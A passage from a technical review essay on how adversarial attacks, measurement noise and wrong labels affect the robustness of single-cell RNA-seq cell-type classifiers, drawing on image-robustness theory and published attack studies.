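*Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) describes the general case, in which any line through the gap between two classes is perfectly accurate, but only one is as robust as the gap permits. Finding that line requires examples from the edges of both classes, and small training sets contain few of them. For cell types with fewer than 100 cells, Fievet and colleagues created more by resampling expression values from the cells they had, which adds little information about the edges of the type.

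Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide the margin by the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the score changes with the input. By this ratio, a cell with a margin of 0.5 and a gradient norm of 1 is as far from the boundary as a cell with a margin of 5 and a norm of 10. If the same network scored both cells, the first cell's small margin suggests that it resembles the other type, while the second cell's steep slope suggests that its prediction is confident but easy to overturn. This comparison doesn't work between two networks, because their scores may be on different scales.

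### Image classes have enough room

For images, overlap does not seem to be the problem. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a dataset r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. They proved that a perfectly accurate classifier that withstands every change of size up to r then exists:

1. Give each class a score equal to the input's distance from the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and choose the class with the lowest score.
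2. A member of a class scores 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other class.
3. If the input moves by up to r, each distance changes by up to r, so each score changes by up to 1.
4. The correct class therefore still has the lowest score, or at worst ties for it when the change is exactly r.

This is again the ratio of margin to steepness. The margin is at least 2, and it shrinks by at most 2/r for each unit of change.

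To see whether real images meet the condition, Yang and colleagues searched four datasets for the closest pair of training images with different labels. They measured distances in the ℓ∞ norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Collection | Usual attack budget | Distance needed | Closest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 |
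| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| Larger photographs (Restricted ImageNet) | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 |

All four collections pass once a few duplicates and very noisy pictures are removed. *OCCAM* (2024) reports similar gaps between the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, measured in several norms and on features extracted by several networks.

Ordinary training still produced fragile networks. The table shows results for the small photographs. Steepness is the largest change in the scores per unit of change in the input, averaged over test pictures. TRADES is a training method that penalises steep scores.

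| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Steepness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 426 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26 |
| TRADES, strongest setting | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13 |
| The same with dropout | 84.7% | 52.3% | 8 |

An attack far smaller than the gap between classes reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to zero. Since the classes do not overlap, the cause must be the boundary or the slope of the scores. After adversarial training, the network withstood the attack on about 93% of training pictures but only 43.5% of test pictures. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed this difference.

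Less steep networks were usually, but not always, more robust. On the digits, strengthening the penalty in TRADES cut the steepness of one network from 7.8 to 2.9, but accuracy under attack fell from 96.7% to 93.7%, probably because the margins shrank too. All these networks date from 2020, and none classified biological data.

### Whether cell types meet the same condition

We would learn little from repeating this measurement on cells, because almost any two cells would count as separated. At the sequencing depth of the example B cell from PBMC3k, one molecule of a gene has a log value of 1.11. Two cells almost never yield RNA from exactly the same set of genes, so two cells at that depth nearly always differ by about 1.1 or more in at least one gene. That makes them r-separated for an r of about 0.55, even if both are B cells.

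Scaling widens the gap further. One molecule of a gene found in 1% of cells can raise its scaled value by ten units, which allows an r of 5, far more than the budget of 1 to 1.2 that Sadria and colleagues used. The data would pass this test even if the labels were random, so a fairer test would be whether a cell's nearest neighbour of another type is clearly further away than its nearest neighbour of the same type.

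The theorem applies to whole populations, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that gaps between sampled pictures do not prove a gap between the populations. They also point out that in an earlier theoretical example where accuracy and robustness conflict, the classes are not separated, partly because they follow normal distributions, whose tails extend without limit. Counting noise creates a similar problem for cells, because a naive T cell could by chance yield the same counts as a memory cell, so the classes are not strictly separated. The more useful question is how often such cells occur, which depends on where the labels come from.

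Cell types defined by clustering gene expression may not overlap, but they may still touch. If T cells vary continuously from naive to memory, for example, the clustering has to cut this continuum somewhere, and two nearly identical cells on either side of the cut get different labels. No classifier can predict both labels correctly and also keep its predictions unchanged when those cells change slightly. *Synaptic Dendritic Neuron Model (scDNM) for Cell Type Classification* (2026) warns that several clusters may be different states of one lineage. If the labels come from surface proteins instead, cells with different labels can have the same RNA profile, so the types can overlap.

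B cells and monocytes therefore probably meet a population version of the condition for small budgets, although nobody seems to have measured the gap between them in a way that allows for noise. If a small attack changed the predicted label from one to the other, that would suggest a badly placed boundary or a steep score. For naive and memory T cells, a successful small attack may only reflect how similar the cells are.

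### Which new labels the attacks produced

If similarity between cell types is the main cause, attacks should mostly change a cell's predicted type to a closely related one. Fievet and colleagues report the new labels for the four clusters they attacked with their gradient method, CGD, against both the SVM and the neural network.

| Original label | New label from the SVM | New label from the network |
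|---|---|---|
| CD8 T cells | Memory CD4 T cells | NK cells |
| Smooth muscle cells | Fibroblasts | Fibroblasts |
| Mesenchymal cells | Kidney cells | Kidney epithelial cells |
| Macrophages | Malignant cells | Monocytes |

Several of these pairs are related cell types. CD8 T cells and NK cells both kill infected cells, and some macrophages develop from monocytes. But CGD always targets the type that the classifier ranked second, so the new labels show only that ranking. They are weak evidence of what an attack without this restriction would do, because the boundary with the second-ranked type may not be the nearest.

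The two classifiers also give different runners-up for three of the four clusters. This could be because they used different sets of genes, but it shows that the runner-up depends on the model as well as on the cells.

The number of altered genes does not clearly follow similarity either. With α and ε at 0.5, CGD changed 151 genes to get CD8 T cells classified as NK cells, but 1,806 to get macrophages classified as monocytes. These clusters come from different datasets with separately trained networks, so a comparison within PBMC3k is slightly better. There, the attack on FCGR3A+ monocytes altered 296 genes, about twice as many as the attack on CD8 T cells, despite using larger steps (α and ε at 1). If similarity to the other type of monocyte made these cells easy to misclassify, one would expect the attack to need fewer genes, though the new label is not reported.

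The single-gene attack's results are more informative because the attack does not target a particular cell type. In *adverSCarial, generate and analyze the vulnerability of scRNA-seq*, Fievet adds a demonstration on a small marker-based classifier, excluding the 14 best-known marker genes from the attack.

| Gene | Classifier | Original label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPS27, switched off | SVM | Naive CD4 T | Memory CD4 T |
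| ACTB | CHETAH (hierarchy) | Memory CD4 T | Naive CD4 T |
| ICAM1, switched on | scType (markers) | Naive B | Endothelial |
| PF4, switched on | Demonstration classifier (markers) | Dendritic | Platelet |
| CAMKK2 | Neural network | CD8 T | FCGR3A+ monocyte |

Two of the five changes are between closely related cell types. Marker-based classifiers account for two of the three distant changes, as expected, because a rule that treats one gene as a sign of platelets can label any cell a platelet, however different the rest of its profile. The five changes are also selected examples, so they can't show whether changes between related types are more common than chance. A full list of the 185 successful attacks on scType that switched a gene on or off would show this, but the published counts do not pair old labels with new ones.

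The attack that changed the network's label from CD8 T cell to monocyte probably used an impossible expression value, so it is weaker evidence against similarity than it appears. In the PBMC3k survey, only values 100,000 times the largest in the dataset changed the network's label, and at that distance similarity hardly matters. In a network built from ReLUs, each class's score eventually rises or falls linearly as one gene's expression increases, so every cell, whatever its type, eventually gets the label whose score rises fastest.

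The number of successful attacks fits this explanation. If changing a given gene in a given direction leaves all nine cell types with the same label, eight of them have changed label. With 13,714 genes and two directions, that would make 219,424 successful attacks, and Fievet and colleagues counted about 200,000.

### Removing a cell's neighbours

A cell's label can also be easy to change without altering the cell's own profile. In the CohortHijack experiments, Vashagh and Vashagh did this by removing other cells from the dataset. The removals could affect the label only through the step that combines the cell's prediction with those for its neighbours.

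In the main experiments, this step gives equal weight to the cell's own probabilities and the weighted average of its neighbours' probabilities. With two types, a cell keeps its label as long as its own probability for that label and its neighbours' average add up to more than 1. Suppose the classifier gives a cell a 45% probability of being a memory cell, and its neighbours average 60%. The combined value is 52.5%, so the cell counts as a memory cell. Removing a few neighbours that look like memory cells could lower the neighbours' average to 54% and the combined value to 49.5%, which would change the label. If the cell's own probability were 95%, the neighbours' average would have to fall below 5% to change the label. Cells near the boundary should therefore be much easier to relabel.

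Vashagh and Vashagh therefore ranked correctly labelled cells by confidence and drew 100 targets from the less confident ones for each combination of dataset, classifier and random seed, for a total of 1,200. The table shows how many of these targets changed label when the attack removed 5% of the cells.

| Dataset and classifier | Random cells removed | Nearest cells removed | Cells with the same label removed |
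|---|---|---|---|
| Paul15, SVM | 1.6% | 11.3% | 17.4% |
| Paul15, logistic regression | 1.4% | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| PBMC3k, SVM | 0.4% | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| PBMC3k, logistic regression | at most 1.3% | at most 1.3% | at most 1.3% |

Removing cells with the target's label worked best on Paul15, even though this method doesn't use distance. One reason may be that removing 5% of the whole dataset can take out a large share of one type. If a type makes up 10% of the cells, the attack removes half of it.

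On Paul15, the search for the most damaging cells changed 24.3% of the SVM's targets and 19.7% of those for logistic regression. Successful attacks on logistic regression typically removed 1.27% of the cells. For both classifiers, successful attacks changed fewer than 0.4% of the other labels on average. A simpler search changed only 18.0% and 13.7% of the targets, respectively, and it did worse when it could choose from more cells. Even the best results may therefore understate how many of these targets are vulnerable.

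Vashagh and Vashagh varied the weight given to a cell's neighbours. At a weight of zero, removing cells with the same label had no effect. When the neighbours counted twice as much as the cell itself, removing these cells changed 31.8% of the targets for the SVM and 32.7% for logistic regression.

They suggest that Paul15 is more vulnerable because its cell populations overlap or lie along developmental transitions. That would fit the similarity explanation, but the two datasets differ in many other ways. The flip rates also do not apply to cells in general, because of how the targets were chosen. Among the chosen cells, confidence did not consistently predict whether a cell's label would change. This may count against the simple link between margin and vulnerability, or the cells may have been too alike in confidence for the link to show.

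CellTypist, a widely used annotation program, first labels each cell independently, then groups the cells into many small clusters and gives each cluster its majority label. In a second experiment, Vashagh and Vashagh compared 30 "context-sensitive" cells from PBMC3k, whose independent and majority labels disagreed, with 30 more secure, "initially stable" cells, whose labels agreed.

| Cells | Share removed | Random | Nearest | Same label |
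|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-sensitive | 1% | 26.7% | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Context-sensitive | 2% | 27.3% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Initially stable | 1% | 4.0% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Initially stable | 2% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 3.3% |

Of the 30 cells in each group, 14 context-sensitive cells (46.7%) changed label, compared with one cell (3.3%) in the other group. The groups are small, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. It is partly a result of how the cells were selected, because a context-sensitive cell already gets its final label from its cluster, so a change of cluster can easily alter that label. The independent predictions stayed the same in all 840 tests.

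CellTypist rebuilds its clusters after each removal, and about 10% of the other cells' majority labels also changed. This is a useful baseline for attacks on gene expression, because an attack that changes 10% of a pipeline's majority labels has no more effect than losing a few cells during ordinary quality control might have. Vashagh and Vashagh recommend repeating the annotation on several subsamples and giving unstable cells a broader label, such as "CD4 T cell", which would remove the boundary between naive and memory cells.

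### Attacks near the threshold

Studies that relate a cell's margin to the size of the attack that fools its classifier are hard to find. The closest result concerns genetic variants. *SafeGenes* applied FGSM to the internal representations of a model that predicts whether a variant causes disease. The model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks harmful variants above harmless ones, fell from 0.80 to 0.62. Many of the variants that crossed the decision threshold had scored just above it before the attack. This is expected when margins are small, but any shift in the scores, including a random one, will push the closest cases across first. The result also does not explain why those variants scored so close to the threshold.

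Immune cells face a similar classification problem themselves. A T cell has to respond to molecules from a pathogen and ignore those from the body's own cells, and one important difference is how long a molecule stays bound to the T cell's receptors. Molecules called antagonists bind too briefly to trigger a response and can also suppress the response to others. Rademaker, Bengio and François (2019), in *Attack and defence in cellular decision-making*, compare them to adversarial perturbations. In their model, the T cell responds when the following score exceeds a threshold:

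T = Σ Lᵢτᵢᴺ / Σ Lᵢτᵢᵐ

Here Lᵢ is the number of molecules of type i, τᵢ is their binding time, and N and m describe the strength of the activating and suppressing signals. (This version assumes that all the molecules attach at the same rate.)

With N = 1 and m = 0, the score is the average binding time. If 100 molecules bind for 10 seconds each, adding 100 that bind for almost no time halves the score from 10 to 5. Many weak signals add up, as small changes to many genes do. Rademaker and colleagues chose N = 4 and m = 2 to match experiments on T cells. With these values, molecules that bind for almost no time have almost no effect. Adding 100 molecules now lowers the score most, from 100 to 83, when they bind for about 6.4 seconds. The strongest antagonists are therefore closer to the threshold, and experiments on real T cells also found them just below it.

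The comparison with cell types is loose, because T cells classify molecules along a single scale and the result concerns what an attacker adds, not how close the original input was to the boundary. But it does clarify the role of steepness. Rademaker and colleagues also trained a small network to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its score changed almost linearly as one digit gradually turned into the other. After they added a filter that suppresses faint pixels, reducing a value of 0.2 to about 0.01, the score stayed nearly flat around each digit and changed sharply about halfway between them, where people could not tell the digits apart either.

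A classifier score that changes steeply does little harm if the steep part lies in the gap between two classes. When Rademaker and colleagues attacked filtered networks by changing a few pixels strongly, the altered digits that reached the decision boundary were ambiguous or looked like other characters. If a cell-type classifier behaved the same way, a successful attack on a naive T cell would have to produce a profile about halfway to that of a memory cell, which a biologist might also hesitate to label.

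## Measurement noise and wrong labels

According to the noise explanation, ordinary measurement noise in a new sample can fool a classifier, and noise in the training data, in either the expression values or the labels, makes the classifier easier for an attacker to fool. These two claims need different evidence because a network can resist a lot of random noise and still fail after a small, well-chosen change.

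### Three kinds of noise in the counts

Sampling makes every count uncertain. The example B cell from PBMC3k yielded six molecules from MS4A1. If the laboratory could measure the same cell again at the same depth, the count would typically fall between four and eight, or log values from 2.2 to 2.9. A gene with an expected count of one would yield no molecules in 37% of repeats.

The procedure also misses transcripts. If it captures one RNA molecule in ten, it will miss a gene with five molecules in the cell 59% of the time. Researchers call such a false zero a dropout. *Cell-JEPA* (2026) puts dropout rates above 90% and warns that models trained to reconstruct expression values may learn measurement artefacts. That dropout rate is close to the share of zeros in the example cell, but some of those genes were probably silent, so the share of false zeros is probably lower.

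Batch effects are differences that arise when laboratories prepare or sequence samples separately. They can shift the same genes in every cell of a sample, whereas sampling noise is largely independent between genes. *CellxPert* (2026) lists dropout and batch effects among the main weaknesses of single-cell data and adds that wrong cell labels can make these problems worse.

### Why random noise is a weak attack

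Random noise is spread across all d input dimensions, so typically only 1/√d of its length lies along the gradient, while an attacker can align the entire change with the gradient. A random change therefore has to be about √d times longer than the most efficient adversarial change to reach a linear classifier's decision boundary.

With 2,500 genes, √d is 50. If a cell is at a Euclidean distance of 1 from the boundary, an attacker may need to change each gene's value by only 0.02 to cross it, while random noise has to change each value by about 1. The table shows how often random changes of different lengths would cross a flat boundary at that distance.

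| Length of the random change | Typical change per gene | Share that cross the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | practically 0 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 25 | 0.5 | 2.3% |
| 50 | 1.0 | 16% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 31% |

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved the √d relationship for linear classifiers and for nonlinear ones with sufficiently flat boundaries. They also considered an attacker who can choose the best change within m random directions. This attacker needs a change about √(d/m) times the shortest distance to the boundary. Controlling 25 of 2,500 directions reduces the factor from 50 to 10, so almost entirely random noise becomes much more dangerous if an attacker can control a small part of it.

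The flatness condition is strict. It sets a minimum radius for the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side. For an attacker who can use 250 of 2,500 directions, one typical setting of the theorem requires this radius to be at least 64 times the cell's distance from the boundary. For a single random direction, the radius must be over 13 million times that distance, so we can conclude little from the proof about pure random noise in a real network. In experiments on four image networks, however, the distances that Fawzi and colleagues measured agreed with the formula to within 10% on average, even when the attacker could use only a hundredth of the directions.

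Batch effects are more dangerous than independent noise of the same length. Random noise of length 10 typically moves a cell 0.2 towards or away from the boundary. A batch shift of length 10 moves every cell in the batch by 2 if its direction has a correlation of 0.2 with the gradient. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) extended the theory to correlated noise, sparse noise and rounding errors, but they tested it on image classifiers.

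### How errors under noise reveal nearby boundaries

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, trained networks to tell pairs of image classes apart. For each image, they found a small adversarial change and then tried 2,000 random changes of up to 2, 5 or 10 times its length. The table shows median results on test images. The last three columns cover only images on which the attack could fool the network, and an image counts if any of its 2,000 random changes altered the network's label.

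| Images | Fooled by the attack | Random, up to 2 times | Random, up to 5 times | Random, up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 90% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 41% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 53% | 0.1% | 13% | 57% |
| Road signs (GTSRB) | 77% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36% |

On larger photographs from ImageNet, the attack fooled a standard network on 94% of images, while random changes ten times as large fooled it on 2.5% of those images.

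Sutton and colleagues also proved that random noise of length up to δ crosses a flat boundary at distance ε with a probability of at most ½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2), where n is the number of inputs. If the boundaries for the small photographs were flat, random noise ten times as long as the distance to the boundary would fool the network on at most about one image in 5,000, even with 2,000 attempts, but it fooled the network on 41%. Curved boundaries could explain this, but the attack may also have overestimated the shortest distance. If the true distance was half the estimate, the noise was 20 times as long as the distance, and five or six in 2,000 attempts would cross even a flat boundary.

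Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that errors under random noise reveal how close the nearest adversarial error is. If a linear classifier mislabels a share μ of noisy copies of an input, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ per feature, the distance to the boundary is

distance = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

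For a cell with noise of 0.5 per gene and an error rate of 1%, this gives a distance of 1.16. With 2,500 genes, the noise has a typical length of 25. Ford and colleagues compared the formula with the distances that PGD found in networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For most images, the distance was close to the prediction, so the networks could be easy to fool without having strangely shaped boundaries.

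The two studies agree once the amount of noise is considered. With 2,500 genes, noise must be about 21 times as long as the distance to the boundary to cause errors 1% of the time. Most of Sutton and colleagues' random changes were much shorter than that relative to the number of inputs. Tests with random noise can therefore detect a nearby boundary only if they use large noise or many noisy copies. If a network correctly labels 2,000 noisy copies of a cell, with noise of 0.5 per gene, its true error rate could still be 0.15%. The boundary could then be only 1.5 away, or 0.03 per gene.

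The same formula explains why training on noisy copies often gives little protection against attacks that shift every gene. A shift of 0.1 in each of 2,500 genes has a length of 5. Random noise needs a standard deviation of 2.1 per gene to cause 1% errors at that distance, which is more than twice the total standard deviation of a scaled gene. Sutton and colleagues found that even large random noise during training barely reduced CIFAR-10 networks' vulnerability and greatly lowered their accuracy, while Ford and colleagues found a moderate improvement in robustness.

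Kindermans and Staats (2022) had more success in *When adversarial examples are excusable*. On an artificial visual task with a practically unlimited supply of training images, Gaussian noise removed most adversarial errors. A network can average out the added noise with that many examples, but 900 cells would be too few.

### Tests that corrupt cells at random

Recent tests of cell models mostly use random corruption. *A vision foundation model for single-cell biology via spatial gene cartography* (2026) removed genes at random and reduced the counts to as little as a tenth of the original depth. At a tenth, scGPT scored 0.28, scFoundation 0.23, the new model scVision 0.20 and Geneformer 0.16. scVision's score was 76% of its score on the full data, which implies a full-data score of about 0.26. But scVision scored higher at half depth (0.31) than on the full data, so differences of a few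 hundredths may mean little.

Thinning shifts expression values in a consistent pattern, as batch effects do. If the example B cell had yielded 490 molecules instead of 4,903, a single molecule would have a normalised log value of 3.06 instead of 1.11, and many other genes would drop to zero. A model may therefore fail under thinning even if it withstands independent noise of the same length.

Very low sequencing depth also makes the labels unreliable. *Benchmarking cell-type deconvolution in cross-platform transcriptomic data* therefore labelled cells at full depth and kept those labels when it reduced the data to as little as 0.002% of the reads, or about two reads per cell. It tested estimates of the proportions of cell types in a sample, not the labelling of single cells, but a robustness test for cell-type classifiers could use the same design.

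*Open World Knowledge Aided Single-Cell Foundation Model with Robust Cross-Modal Cell-Language Pre-training* corrupted the training data as well, by altering the values of some genes and mismatching cells with their text descriptions. None of these tests searched for the most damaging change. The attacks by Fievet, Sadria and Skovorodnikov and their colleagues searched for it, but did not vary sequencing depth or the rate of wrong labels.

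### Where wrong labels come from

Training labels usually come from analysts who cluster the cells and judge their marker genes, which *scDiagnostics* describes as subjective. *MarkerMap* adds that labels often come from different processing pipelines. Many researchers now copy labels from a large reference atlas instead, using a program that gives each candidate type a probability. *AnnQ* points out that most workflows keep only the top label, so a label with a probability of 51% is recorded the same way as one with 99%.

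Errors should be most common between similar types, where a difference of a few molecules can put a cell on the wrong side of the boundary between them. Missed transcripts make this worse when they come from one of the few genes that distinguish two subtypes.

The share of wrong labels is hard to determine. *scReClassify*, which presents a method for correcting cell labels, says only that the usual approaches can often identify most cells correctly. Measuring the error rate would require checking labels against independent evidence, such as surface proteins. In experiments on label noise, researchers set the rate themselves, from 5% to 90%.

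### How a wrong label makes correct cells vulnerable

A network trained for long enough can fit every label in its training set, including the wrong ones. If a B cell is mislabelled "T cell", the fitted network must predict "T cell" for that cell's exact measurements. An attacker can then change the network's prediction for a nearby, correctly labelled B cell by shifting its measurements towards those of the mislabelled one.

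Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, turned this into a theorem. It has four conditions:

1. N balls of radius ρ together contain at least a share c₁ of the population.
2. Each ball contains at least c₂/N of the population, all from one class.
3. Each training label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others.
4. The classifier fits all m training labels, where m is at least (N/(ηc₂)) · ln(N/δ).

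Then, with enough samples, every ball contains a mislabelled example with probability at least 1 − δ. Any two points in a ball are at most 2ρ apart, so an attacker with a budget of 2ρ can fool the classifier on at least a share c₁ of the population. For example, if 100 equally populated balls cover 90% of cells and 5% of labels are wrong, about 17,000 training cells are enough for this to hold with at least 95% probability.

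The argument is weak for cells because the balls must be large. If measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each of 2,500 genes, two cells of the same type are typically 71 apart, or about 1.4 per gene. With balls large enough to hold many such cells, the argument only guarantees that very large changes to the input can fool the classifier.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, remove the requirement that each ball hold a single class. They cover any bounded region of the data with N balls of radius ρ/2, and let μ be the share of the population in that region. If the training set has at least (8N/(μη)) · ln(2N/δ) examples, then for every classifier that fits the training labels, an attacker who can move inputs by up to ρ can fool it on at least μ/4 of the population.

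However, N, the number of training examples the theorem requires, can grow exponentially with the number of features. For handwritten digits, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem would need about 10⁷⁸⁴ training images, although wrong labels clearly harm networks trained on 50,000. They also proved that no better guarantee can hold for every classifier and dataset. For points on a sphere in d dimensions, a classifier can fit up to 1.01ᵈ examples, including wrong labels, and stay robust almost everywhere. By that formula, the limit for 2,500 genes would be over 60 billion cells.

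Such a classifier would confine each error to a tiny region around one cell, but real networks don't seem to do this. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that networks behave more smoothly away from the data, so an error region that is narrow among real samples can widen in directions in which samples do not vary. They illustrate this with a T-shaped error region. The stem touches the data at one mislabelled point, and the crossbar lies above many correctly labelled points, so an attacker can move those points into the crossbar by pushing them off the data.

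### Why fitted noise can leave accuracy intact

A linear example shows how much fitting wrong labels can harm a classifier when the dataset is small. Suppose there are 900 training cells and 2,500 genes, each gene has independent noise of 1, and the average cell lies 10 from the classifier's boundary. Then suppose 45 of the cells, or 5%, are mislabeled.

1. The noise in each cell has a length of about 50 and a direction almost unrelated to that of any other cell.
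2. To fit one wrong label, the classifier adds weight along that cell's noise. If the usual margin is M, the score has to move by 2M, which takes a weight of 2M/50 = 0.04M.
3. The 45 additions point in nearly unrelated directions, so their combined length is √45 × 0.04M = 0.27M.
4. The original gradient had a length of 0.10M. The new one has a length of √(0.10² + 0.27²)M = 0.29M.

The average cell's distance from the boundary falls from 10 to about 3.5. For new cells, the added weights mostly cancel and the error rate rises only to about 0.02%, so an ordinary accuracy test would miss this change. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves a general version, in which fitting noise greatly increases the error under attack even when the true relationship is robust.

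Sanyal and colleagues saw the same effect in a neural network. They took one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1, made 4,000 noisy copies and gave some of them the wrong label. With little noise in the images, the copies were so alike that the network could not fit the wrong labels and stayed robust. With a noise variance of 1, it fitted all the wrong labels. Over a range of label-noise rates, its test error stayed near zero while its error under PGD attack rose sharply.

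This result suggests that measurement noise and label noise reinforce each other. Noisy expression values make each cell unique, which lets a network memorise a wrong label without changing its prediction for other cells.

The network learned the correct labels first and the wrong ones later. After 20 training steps it was accurate and hard to fool, but after 160 it was much easier to fool. Stopping training early may therefore help when labels are unreliable.

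Adversarial training also partly resists wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of a set of handwritten digits, or roughly 9,000 images. An ordinary network fitted every label. An adversarially trained network failed to fit 997 labels, 994 of them from the randomised group, so it still learned most of the random labels.

Adversarial training also tends not to fit rare but correctly labelled examples. On CIFAR-10, ordinary test accuracy fell from 95.3% to 81.6% under the strongest adversarial training. Accuracy on a rare cell type could fall in the same way, since a few unusual cells can look like labelling mistakes.

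However, correct labels alone do not make a network robust. Sanyal and colleagues found that robustness improved further when they trained on the 100 detailed classes of another image set and then merged the predictions into broader classes. A cell classifier could similarly be trained on T-cell subtypes and report only "T cell", although subtype labels probably contain more errors.

### Random errors and human errors

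The theorems assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Paleka and Sanyal proved that such errors can be almost as harmful as errors chosen by an attacker, provided that the budget doubles and the training set grows by a logarithmic factor. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 labels from human annotators, about 9% of which were wrong even after a majority vote. These networks were almost as robust as those trained on clean labels, while random errors at the same rate did more harm. People tended to mislabel unusual pictures, which had fewer ordinary pictures nearby for the wrong labels to affect.

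Errors in cell labels are probably even less random, because the labels depend on gene expression. Mistakes near the cut between two subtypes may make the boundary there more irregular without affecting distant types. If an analyst gives a whole cluster the wrong name, the network can learn that name as a consistent rule instead of memorising isolated errors. A network trained on labels copied from an atlas can likewise learn another classifier's boundary, including its mistakes. Tests that assign cells random types may therefore overstate how much label errors reduce robustness between very different types, such as B cells and monocytes.

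Most tests on single-cell data do just that, and they measure accuracy, not robustness to attack:

- *HyGAnno* corrupted 10–90% of the labels in reference data. All five methods it compared got worse as the rate rose, and all had failed by 90%.
- *scBridge embraces cell heterogeneity in single-cell RNA-seq and ATAC-seq data integration* shuffled 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels of 4,644 blood cells. The method scJoint, which had come second with clean labels, fell behind two others at a rate of just 5%.
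- *Incorporating hierarchical information into multiple instance learning for patient phenotype prediction* gave random types to 25% and 50% of cells, and its predictions about patients became less accurate.
- *Prior-guided factorization for reliable imputation of scRNA-seq data* compared random, cluster-based and expert labels as guides for filling in missing expression values. Expert labels worked best, but cluster-based labels also did well.

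In a more realistic test, *Disentangling batch effects and biological signals across conditions in single-cell transcriptome* swapped labels between two specific cell types in simulated data. Its model, Kanade, still grouped the 600 mislabelled cells, out of 6,000, with their true types, so the wrong labels had little effect on its internal representation. The test included no adversarial attack, so the evidence linking wrong labels to adversarial vulnerability still comes from work on images and from theory.

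### Why robustness needs more cells than accuracy

A classifier can also fit noise when every label is correct. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studied two classes whose averages are negatives of each other, with normally distributed noise in every feature. The simplest classifier for this case uses the average of the training examples as its weights, after reversing the signs of those from the second class.

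The table shows this classifier applied to 2,500 genes. Each gene averages 0.22 in one cell type and −0.22 in the other, with a noise of 1.

| Training cells | Error rate on new cells | Shift per gene that takes an average cell to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1% | 0.06 |
| 10 | practically 0 | 0.16 |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.22 |

When a classifier is trained on a single cell, most of its weights reflect that cell's noise. The effects of these weights largely cancel on a new cell, so the classifier is still 99% accurate. But the effects add up when an attacker shifts every gene in the worst direction. Training on more cells averages out the noise and raises the shift needed to fool the classifier almost fourfold. The needed shift keeps growing long after the test error has stopped improving.

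Schmidt and colleagues studied a model in which one example is just enough to train an accurate classifier. They proved that training a classifier to resist a shift of ε in every feature takes about ε²√d examples, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. Here d is the number of features, and ε is measured relative to the difference between the classes. No learning algorithm can do substantially better in this model. With ten times as many genes, a classifier would need about 3.2 times as many examples.

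Real images show a similar gap. Like Yang and colleagues, Schmidt and colleagues found that a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 withstood attacks on far more of its training images than its test images. As the training set of house-number images grew, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before accuracy under attack did.

The requirement depends on the data. If every feature has only two possible values, a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer value can be robust after a single example. Cell data come close to this if the classifier uses only whether each gene is detected. In the example B cell, the smallest non-zero log value is 1.11, so with a threshold of 0.5, a shift of 0.1 in every gene would not change any of the rounded values. However, rounding discards differences in amount and does not stop an attacker who can add whole molecules.

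Unlabelled cells could supply much of the extra data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into a part for accuracy and a part for stability, which is whether the prediction stays the same when the input changes. Only the accuracy part needs labels. The paper's method improved robustness on digits and small photographs. It could suit single-cell biology, where unlabelled profiles are plentiful and labels are uncertain.

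However, more data do not always reduce the accuracy that classifiers lose on ordinary inputs when they are trained to resist attacks. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved that in some simple models, additional examples at first increase this loss. More data of the same kind also cannot remove every weakness. Kindermans and Staats used practically unlimited training images and found that ordinary errors lay close to the true boundary, but adversarial errors lay almost everywhere. About 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared when the attack could produce only images that the task itself could generate.

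## Whether the altered features carry biological signal

An attack can exploit noise that a network has fitted, but it can also exploit patterns that persist in new data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many adversarial perturbations alter features that predict the class but that a small change to the input can reverse. Their experiments used only images. The equivalent question for cells is whether attacks succeed by altering signal genes, whose expression differs between cell types in the population and not just in the training sample.

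### Features that predict well but break easily

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is

useful if E[y · f(x)] > 0

robustly useful if E[min y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Here E is the average over the population, and the minimum covers every change δ that the budget allows. A useful but non-robust feature meets only the first condition, because an attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

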